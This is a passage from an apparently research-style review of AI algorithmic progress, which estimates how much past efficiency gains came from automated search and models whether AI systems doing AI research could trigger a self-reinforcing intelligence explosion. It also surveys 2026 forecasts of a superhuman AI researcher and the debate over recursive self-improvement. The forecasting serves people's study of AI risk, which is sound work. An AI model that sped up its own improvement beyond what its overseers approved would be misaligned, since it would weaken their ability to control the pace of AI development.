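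Multiplying the separate results would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design work best together, so replacing one does more harm than its share of the whole would suggest. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts models (a factor of 2), better data (3) and better tokenisers (1.6) raises the total to only about 76.

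The rest could come from changes that are worth more at larger scale. To test this, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute. They assumed that no model can get below a loss of 1.9. Ten times more compute cut the loss above 1.9 by about 19% for the Transformer and about 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. A Transformer with older components scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the later refinements explain little of this growth.

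The other change that depends on scale is a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Under the 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the Chinchilla team at DeepMind found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The difference matters little for small models but a lot for large ones.

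Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these gains to a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> calculations:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 scaling rule | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected scaling rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
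| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and the corrected scaling rule together account for 88% of the total, which is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team thinks better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

### Doubts about the total

The largest LSTM in these experiments used about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000. Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, calls this extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at the small end, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total also differs between versions of the paper, from 6,930 in the abstract presented at ICML in 2026 to about 21,400 in an earlier version that ran to 2025. The share due to scale-dependent changes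 is steadier, at close to 90% in both the abstract and the current version.

Ho finds the argument about scale fairly persuasive but doubts that it explains everything. His best guess, including post-training (everything done to a model after its initial training on text), is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, although the two models' designs are not very different. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data. Beren Millidge makes the same case in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*.

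Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, trained small models using combinations of model recipes and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. They expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models. They also point out that the main benefit of better recipes may be that they make large training runs possible, which this measure misses.

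Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the main finding and goes further. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have been worth perhaps a factor of ten in total, counting better data, methods for handling longer texts, and tuning for particular hardware separately. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it and cost $73. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware-specific tuning and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes says he is not an expert.

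A reader replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six of more than 40 innovations, and listed many from recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models. A co-author answered that the innovations from those models came after the period the paper covers.

### Who found what

The next table lists the main innovations and where each came from. Most of the gain figures come from the tests on small models, so they overlap and cannot be multiplied together.

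| Innovation | Gain | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 (extrapolated) | People at Google, 2017 |
| Corrected scaling rule | 3.7 (calculated for 2023) | People at DeepMind, 2022 |
| Mixture-of-experts | about 2 (from other studies) | Academic researchers, 1991; people at Google adapted it to large language models in 2017 |
| Normalising a layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 | Several research groups, by 2019 |
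| Adam optimiser, compared with plain gradient descent | 1.67 | Two academic researchers, 2014 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 | People at the Chinese company Zhuiyi, 2021 |
| SwiGLU activation | 1.17 | A Google researcher, 2020, using a function that an automated search had found |
| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 | Two academic researchers, 2019 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 | Academic researchers, 2016 |

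Only SwiGLU has any connection to automated search. The later innovations on the reader's list, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, also appear to be human designs, judging by their developers' papers.

### Swish and the gate

SwiGLU combines a function called Swish with a gate. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, found Swish by building formulas from a list of simple operations and training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with each one. They tried every formula in the smaller search spaces. In the larger ones, which held up to about 10<sup>12</sup> formulas, they used a controller like the one in Zoph and Le's architecture search. The best result was

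*Swish*(*x*) = *x* × *sigmoid*(β*x*)

where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Swish transferred well to larger image models, and raised the accuracy of one on ImageNet by 0.9 percentage points compared with ReLU.

Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had proposed the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU) for reinforcement learning before the search found Swish. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that SiLU is the same as Swish with β = 1, the version SwiGLU uses. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also credits Elfwing's group with the function, but calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search.

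Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, combined Swish with the gated linear unit, a human design from 2016. In these gated layers, the activation function applies to one of the two signals that the layer multiplies together. Shazeer tested several activation functions with and without the gate. The table shows the logarithm of each model's perplexity after full training, where lower is better:

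| Activation function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU (a human design) | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

Swish was slightly worse than ReLU without the gate and no better than GELU with it. Even a gated layer with no activation function reached 1.648, so nearly all the improvement came from the gate. Narang, Fedus and colleagues also found in their 2021 retest that gated layers with Swish and GELU both helped.

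SwiGLU nonetheless became the most widely used of these variants in language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Without the search that found Swish, developers could have used the GELU version with no measurable loss. Shazeer could not explain why the gated layers worked and attributed their success to "divine benevolence", so human design in this field can also involve much trial and error.

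### Squared ReLU and image distortions

Squared ReLU is easier to credit to search. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes the search that found it, which tested about 25,000 programs, starting from copies of the Transformer. Random programs failed far more often in this search space than in those of most architecture searches. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Other researchers had studied similar functions, but So and colleagues believed they were the first to show that one helped Transformers.

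In their tests, squared ReLU also did better than SwiGLU and needed no extra parameters. Nemotron-4 and the nanoGPT speedrun have used it, but most large language models kept SwiGLU. Squared ReLU is not among the changes Gundlach and colleagues counted.

In image recognition, Google's AutoAugment (2018) searched for combinations of distortions, such as rotations and colour changes, to apply to training pictures. It improved accuracy, and other researchers adopted it. A year later, a Google team got similar results with RandAugment, which picks distortions at random and has only two settings to tune. As in neural architecture search, much of the benefit came from the list of options people had drawn up.

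### An upper bound on search's share

None of these papers estimates how much of the total came from automated search, so the following calculation is this reference's own. It gives search all the credit for the gain from activation functions, including the part due to the human-designed gate:

*share* = ln 1.17 / ln 3,360 = 0.157 / 8.12 ≈ 1.9%

This share is an upper bound for the innovations in the table, and the true share is probably much lower. Gundlach and colleagues found that reverting four components together, including SwiGLU, gave a combined gain of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from their separate gains. Shrinking SwiGLU's gain in proportion lowers the share to about 0.4%. The GELU version works just as well, so almost no progress would have been lost without the search.

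The upper bound on automated search's share of progress does not depend much on the uncertain total gain. It is 2.5% if the total was 485-fold and 1.5% if it was 35,860-fold. The starting point matters more. Counting from the first Transformers instead of the LSTM lowers the total to about 9.6-fold and raises the upper bound to 7%.

The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also be far larger than a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites estimates of 7 and 20 at large scales. Because humans designed mixture-of-experts, a larger gain from it would further reduce the share of past progress that came from automated search.

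The bound counts only the search results that developers adopted. If every developer had adopted Primer's full design and its roughly fourfold saving had held at scale, search's share would have been about 15%. The share is therefore low partly because developers chose not to use a promising result.

### Does a small share mean that search is weak?

People may have made nearly all the algorithmic progress only because they did nearly all the research. Nobody has measured what fraction of the field's effort went into automated search, but it was surely small. If it was 2%, and search produced 1.9% of the progress, then search was about as productive per unit of effort as human research.

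Two innovations also make up most of the total, so there are very few cases to judge from. If search received 5% of the effort and was as likely as people to find a major innovation for the same effort, there would still be a 90% chance (0.95<sup>2</sup>) that people found both the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule. Even if search received 30% of the effort, the chance would be about 49%. The lack of a breakthrough from search is therefore weak evidence about how productive search is. The controlled comparisons of search with random choice and well-tuned human designs are better evidence because they do not depend on how many people worked on each.

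Another objection is that lists of innovations omit routine hyperparameter tuning, a form of automated search used throughout machine learning. Programs choose learning rates and other settings for many of the models that researchers train, and these choices matter, as Wen and colleagues' retuning of AdamW showed. But Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, so their comparison leaves out most of the benefit of tuning for old and new methods alike. Their total therefore doesn't measure how much slower research would have been without automatic tuning.

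The corrected scaling rule is a borderline case, because DeepMind found it by training more than 400 models of different sizes and fitting curves to the results. Counting this as search would raise the upper bound to about 18%. But people chose the question, planned the training runs and decided what the curves implied, so it does not fit the definition of automated search.

The most serious gap in the bound is unpublished work inside leading companies. The period covered also ends in 2023, before most language-model-guided search. The only published figure for the effect of such search on a leading model's training is AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, which would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to search's share. But a twofold gain from unpublished searches would be enough to raise the share to about 10%. The bound therefore describes blind search up to 2023 fairly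 well, but provides little information about what AI systems have contributed inside these companies since then.

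## Models of the feedback loop and what the record says about their parameters

Automated search has produced only a small share of past progress, which is weak evidence about whether progress would speed up if AI systems did all the research. Growth models borrowed from economics address that question directly. They reduce the feedback loop to a few numbers. The most important is the returns parameter *r*, which people have tried to estimate from the history of research.

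### How *r* sets the pace

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the total research done so far. The basic model assumes that

*A* = *k* × *R*<sup>r</sup>

where *k* is a constant. For *A* to double, *R* must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. The next doubling requires the same factor again, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research as the last. But in a fully automated laboratory with fixed hardware, doubling the efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run, and they do the work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes

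2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings, if the first takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4, 8, 16 and 32 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months each |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4, 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months |

If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 14 months. No real process can double infinitely many times, so *r* has to fall as software approaches the best the hardware allows. In Eth and Davidson's example of AI researchers writing papers, *r* is about 0.63 when the second doubling takes six papers and 1.7 when it takes three.

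Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days, the first year would bring roughly five years of progress at the current rate, and the second only about one and a half years' worth.

### Estimates from past research

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to count how many times efficiency doubled over some period and divide by the number of times cumulative research doubled. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made a more careful statistical version of this estimate for Epoch AI in 2024. For image recognition, they measured research by the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates:

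| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Image recognition is the closest of these fields to modern AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and at the top, each takes 33% less time. The other fields are weaker guides because SAT solvers, linear programming methods and chess programs don't rely on deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than compute.

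Headcount is also a crude measure of research because it ignores changes in how good the researchers are. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may have come from running more experiments. Errors in the measured rate of progress also lead directly to errors in *r*. For example, Whitfill's correction to the best-known estimate for language models would cut any *r* based on that estimate by a factor of about nine.

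For a broader check, Eth and Davidson compared the typical algorithm for large problems, which improved by 28% a year, with employment in programming, which grew by about 7%. This suggests an *r* of around 4, though they warn against relying on the figure. Their best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds the evidence for *r* above one suggestive, but objects that the data are weak and the models misspecified, and calls for targeted experiments.

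### Adjusting *r* for an automated laboratory

A value measured on human researchers with ever more computing power may not apply to AI researchers with a fixed amount. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the image-recognition estimate and corrects it step by step:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
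| Starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training produces more capable AI researchers as well as more of them | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and other work after initial training add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Earlier progress has already used up some of the best ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

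Without the first adjustment, the same calculation would give 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. The adjustment is based on small machine learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

Davidson and Houlden give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. That 60% is the share of the range above one on a logarithmic scale, so it comes from their uncertainty about *r* and is not further evidence.

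Their full model also accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and the need to run experiments. At its median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last. Most of the speed in this case comes from an initial jump, when full automation makes software progress eight times faster. The loop then roughly sustains this pace until the returns worsen.

Overall, Forethought gives a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that ten years would. These figures also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden guess is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

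### Can labour replace experiments?

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power for 100 experiments a month. AI then multiplies its research labour by 100 but leaves its computing power unchanged. If every idea needs its own experiment, the laboratory still gets 100 results a month. If thinking can fully replace experiments, it gets about 50 times as much done.

Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important:

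| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | about 5,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is below one, a fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on output that no amount of labour can raise. The feedback loop would soon stop reinforcing itself, because additional AI researchers would add almost nothing. Forethought assumes an elasticity of exactly one, so more labour always helps. In its example, 30 AI systems replace each researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast. This 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress only about 15 times faster.

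In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute in the same way, the estimated elasticity was above one, which means labour and compute were substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments of near-frontier size the compute could support, the estimate was below one, which means the two were complements.

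The assumed size of useful experiments matters because better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. If algorithms improved until a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. A feedback loop that relied on experiments of a fixed size could therefore run more of them each year without new chips. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, they grow along with those models, and the number a laboratory can run may not increase.

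Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't increased in recent years either, because training runs grew along with the supply of chips. The progress used to estimate *r* therefore happened without more of these experiments, so holding their number constant might not reduce *r* by much. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment, for instance by finding bugs beforehand and stopping a run once the answer was clear. The researchers could also shift to work that needs less compute, such as writing better scaffolds.

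Interviews with researchers haven't settled how well labour can substitute for compute. AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario estimated that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is one, this estimate implies that 900 times the labour with the same compute would produce about 200 times the research. But the estimate also fits an elasticity of 0.5, if compute starts out much less important than labour, and then 900 times the labour would produce only about 13 times the research. Researchers' estimates of how they would cope with less compute are therefore weak evidence about a laboratory with vastly more labour.

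In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) accept that a compute shortage could dampen the feedback loop. They call the empirical evidence for a recursive loop limited but expect at least some speed-up. They recommend that companies track how they divide their compute and spending, which would help outsiders estimate how far labour can replace experiments.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

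Fixed hardware may also leave fewer improvements to find. If most past gains came from algorithms that work better with more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues concluded, then growth in compute produced much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, which use an earlier version of that study, report that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who used ever larger computers, doubling about every 7 months. For someone limited to 10<sup>18</sup> calculations throughout, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

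Going from 7 months to 13 would cut *r* nearly in half. But the adjusted estimate of 1.2 already includes a cut of about this size, because image classifiers showed a similar difference between progress with growing hardware (a doubling every 9 months) and progress at a fixed level of performance (every 16 months). Applying the cut again would count the same problem twice.

Scale dependence could also make the loop stronger. According to the notes, each increase in compute opens a new pool of algorithms that are useless on smaller machines. Researchers had years to explore the pools available at 10<sup>18</sup> calculations, but a loop that began just after hardware had expanded greatly would start with a pool that hardly anyone had explored. Past rates would then be a poor guide, and could be either too high or too low. The argument also concerns only the initial training on text. Nobody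 has measured whether the later reinforcement learning, probably the largest source of recent gains, depends on scale in the same way.

### What automated search suggests

While an automated search runs, computing power replaces nearly all the research labour. The record therefore shows what happens when compute grows and labour stays close to zero, but in the feedback loop these models describe, labour grows and compute stays fixed.

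Taken at face value, the results of random search suggest an *r* close to zero. If the quality of candidates follows a bell curve, going from 1,000 tries to 2,000 raises the best result by only about 0.19 standard deviations. That gain would double efficiency only if one standard deviation multiplied efficiency by nearly 40, but typical networks in the standard image search spaces differed in accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. Searches that build on earlier finds do better, but most of them levelled off.

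The estimate of *r* for research agents is less extreme. In METR's test on the nanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5% speedup for $10,000. People had already put about $250,000 of work into the contest, so another $10,000 adds about 0.057 doublings of cumulative research. The speedup is about 0.021 doublings of efficiency, so *r* is roughly 0.4. People would have achieved a 4% speedup for the same money, which gives an *r* of about 1.

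These values depend on what counts as past research. If the agent's own spending is the only input, its *r* falls to around 0.01 or less. If the total includes the published research that contestants borrowed, *r* rises above 0.4. The same problem arises in growth models, because AI researchers would also start from everything people had already published.

The record casts more doubt on the model's other main assumption, that doubling efficiency doubles the research input. Suppose the input grows only as *A*<sup>φ</sup>, where φ measures the strength of the feedback. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/r − φ</sup> times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* × φ is greater than one. With φ at 0.5, even an *r* of 2 would only keep the pace constant.

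When NVIDIA's architecture searches made language models faster to run, φ could have been close to one, since the same chips could then run more AI researchers. In a search that proposes random changes, φ is close to zero unless the discovery makes candidates faster to score. For a new optimiser, φ is somewhere in between. Forethought's first adjustment doubles *r* because better training makes AI researchers more capable, which amounts to giving training gains a φ of 2. No search in the record has measured φ directly, and the nearest attempt, AIDE²'s ignition test, was inconclusive.

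Cheap expert-level labour could change these values a great deal by replacing random draws with chosen experiments, and better proposers have raised the returns to search before. But if blind search did badly because compute achieves little without skilled labour, the two inputs look like complements, and adding labour to a loop with fixed hardware should also achieve little. The elasticity might be different once labour is plentiful, so this explanation of blind search's weak results gives some support to the compute bottleneck, but it is not conclusive.

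### The case for a strong loop in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, now makes the leading case for a strong loop. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. AI researchers count as superhuman, roughly, if a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

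Their most important evidence is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused about 80% of the speedup, as METR guesses, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

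Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
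| Extrapolate how much each point on the capability index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that show a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence and several depend on information from Anthropic. The first three leave out any further speedup from automation. This makes their dates conservative if the loop is strong, but it also means that an arrival in 2027 wouldn't show whether *r* is above one, since that would depend on what happened afterwards.

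Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half before and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. With an elasticity of one and equal weights, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Finding ideas faster also uses up the easy ones sooner, so Cotra puts the current increase in labour at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff report informally.

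Other evidence is compatible with a smaller effect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code was no worse or more verbose than the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, the doubling of overall progress would suggest that the compute bottleneck has been fairly loose so far, though it could tighten as labour becomes more plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour could never more than double research output, so most of Cotra's range would be impossible.

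### More cautious forecasts

The measured acceleration might have causes other than a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. A new kind of model can raise the pace without making later discoveries easier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that a feedback loop explained the rapid gains of early 2026 and pointed to signs that Anthropic's Mythos was about five times as large as earlier models. METR's later assessment counts against compute as the explanation for the current pace, but METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 acceleration.

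According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts a lot. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and a July update raised that figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the project's expected dates had hardly changed. Less than three months later, the project changed them sharply in response to one report on one company. Updating on strong evidence is reasonable, but much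 of this evidence remains redacted.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He disagrees mostly about timing, since he expects such a system to lead quickly to much stronger ones. He argues that past observations are noisy and small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

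In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that software improvements alone could sustain an explosion beyond about a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, whereas Forethought expects several successive tenfold gains. Training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a loop that stopped after a tenfold gain would bring forward only about one year of progress at that rate.

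## Whether blind search is a fair comparison for AI systems doing research

People who disagree about the feedback loop often agree about what past searches achieved, but not about whether AI systems doing research would behave like those searches. The forecast here depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class, which is the group of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one.

Most evolutionary searches since the 1980s levelled off, so a forecaster who starts from them will expect recursive self-improvement to level off too. AlphaZero started with random play and became superhuman, which suggests that self-improvement could be fast. Human research communities have made steady progress for decades, but their workforce kept growing. To choose between these precedents, a forecaster has to decide which features of a search determine its outcome and whether AI systems doing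 research share them.

### Four kinds of searcher

| Feature | Blind search | Language-model-guided search | Research agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of proposals | Random changes, nearly all useless | Mostly working code, based on published methods | Similar, but chosen in light of earlier experiments | Uneven, but the source of nearly all major advances up to 2023 |
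| Use of failed experiments | Discards them | Makes little use of them | Sometimes finds the cause, often gives up too early | Can explain a failure and return to the idea years later |
| Freedom to change the question | None | Almost none | Some, rarely used well | Full |
| Cost per trial | One test, which has to be very small | One test and a language model's reply | One experiment and the agent's running costs | One experiment and a researcher's time |
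| Dependence on a fixed evaluator | Total | Nearly total | Heavy, judging by where agents succeed | Lower, because people can distrust a score |

Proposals have changed the most, which is why searches guided by language models need far fewer candidates than blind ones. Research agents also make better use of failures than any blind search. For example, Kimi K3 worked out why an optimiser was taking useless steps. But other agents in the same study rejected good methods because of bugs in their own code.

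People still differ from the other three in their freedom to change the question. For example, rewriting the uncertainty inequality problem helped far more than searching the original version had. The agents that tried to answer two unpublished research questions also had this freedom, but mostly used it to drop their most ambitious goals.

The last two rows differ less than they seem to. A change to a large model takes the same compute to test whoever proposed it, and people also rely on small proxies. The old record is therefore a better guide to problems with evaluation than to the returns from search. Returns to random sampling fell steeply because the proposals were blind, which is weak evidence about a searcher that can reason. An AI researcher would still have to deal with noisy scores, poor transfer and exploitable tests, because these come from the evaluator.

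### Self-improvement that already exists

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, thinks blind search is too narrow a comparison. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argued that human intelligence lies mostly in our tools and culture, not in individual brains. In his view, civilisation is therefore a much larger thinking system that is "already self-improving, and has been for a long time" (quoted in Crivello, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). Chollet argues that this has not led to an intelligence explosion because when one part of the system improves, another becomes the bottleneck, so improvement tends to be linear or to level off.

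Chollet's main example is science. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially and each generation builds on earlier results. He concludes that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he rejects the growing number of published papers as evidence of faster progress, because it measures the resources that science consumes.

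*When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) makes a similar case with an example from the writer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into the computers that help design the next ones. Programs have long done calculations in this process that no person could do. Vinding says the result has been "continued growth, yet hardly an abrupt intelligence explosion".

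These are better comparisons than AutoML-Zero in one respect, because the searchers are intelligent and their discoveries feed back into later research. But whether progress looks linear depends on the unit. For decades, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every couple of years, so the number of transistors grew exponentially while the number of doublings grew linearly. Chollet counts important discoveries, and these can arrive at a steady rate while what people can do with them grows exponentially.

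The feedback in science is also weak and slow. A discovery in physics hardly changes the number of physicists, and training a new one takes more than twenty years. In the growth models' terms, φ is low, so we would not expect science to explode even if *r* were well above one. By contrast, a laboratory that doubled the efficiency of its AI researchers could run twice as many the same day. Chollet's point about bottlenecks still holds, though, because the extra researchers would share the same chips.

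### Insight and blindness

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from history. He thinks earlier self-improving processes were slow because they weren't guided by an understanding of how they worked. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he contrasts "the blindness of natural selection and the lookahead of intelligent foresight". Natural selection can test a change only in a living animal, while a person can reject most bad ideas by thinking about them. Yet natural selection produced the human brain, so even a blind search can produce remarkable results if it runs long enough.

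*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of his posts, explains how a blind process can produce sudden progress without getting any better at searching. One improvement may put another within reach, which may put a third within reach. He thinks this happened between early primates and humans, while natural selection went on "walking at a constant rate". In a cycle, by contrast, the output repeatedly becomes the input. Natural selection did not form such a cycle with the brains it produced, because they did not redesign it.

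In the 2008 debate with Hanson and others, Yudkowsky discussed EURISKO, a program that could edit its own heuristics. He thought it had the right kind of loop for self-improvement but lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search space. He therefore considered its failure weak evidence about a machine that had such knowledge. In 2013 he added an argument from evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour them only if the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. He interprets the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that better wiring had made each addition more valuable, the opposite of steeply diminishing returns.

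Robin Hanson objected to the method because he preferred abstractions already tested on many cases, such as economists' models of growth and innovation, to new ones like insight and recursion that had hardly been tested. He also drew a different lesson from EURISKO, one he credited to Lenat. The lesson was that a system's design is overrated, and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

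Later events give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models made automated search far more productive, as Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight would suggest, but they were first trained on a large share of what people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge. Hanson's objection also identifies a real weakness in Yudkowsky's argument, which is that no past result can count against strong recursive self-improvement if a lack of insight explains every disappointing search.

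Newer systems use language models, which can read and explain the code they are improving. If blind search lacked only insight, these systems' progress should clearly accelerate. The best test of this so far, AIDE²'s ignition test, was inconclusive.

Other critics accept the distinction but question its size. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* cites altruism as evidence that evolution can be ingenious and asks how much better intelligent design really is. Altruism is a weak example, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years, but the question is a good one. The answer varies a lot. Language models have made some mathematical searches far more efficient, but in the test on language-model training, Claude Opus 4.6 only matched a standard tuning method.

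### Learned features and learned algorithms

Jeff Clune, who later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, thinks the record of blind search supports the case for a strong loop, while most people who defend that case try to explain the record away. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn everything needed for general AI: the architectures, the learning algorithms and the training environments. Otherwise, researchers would have to invent dozens of components by hand and then find a way to combine them.

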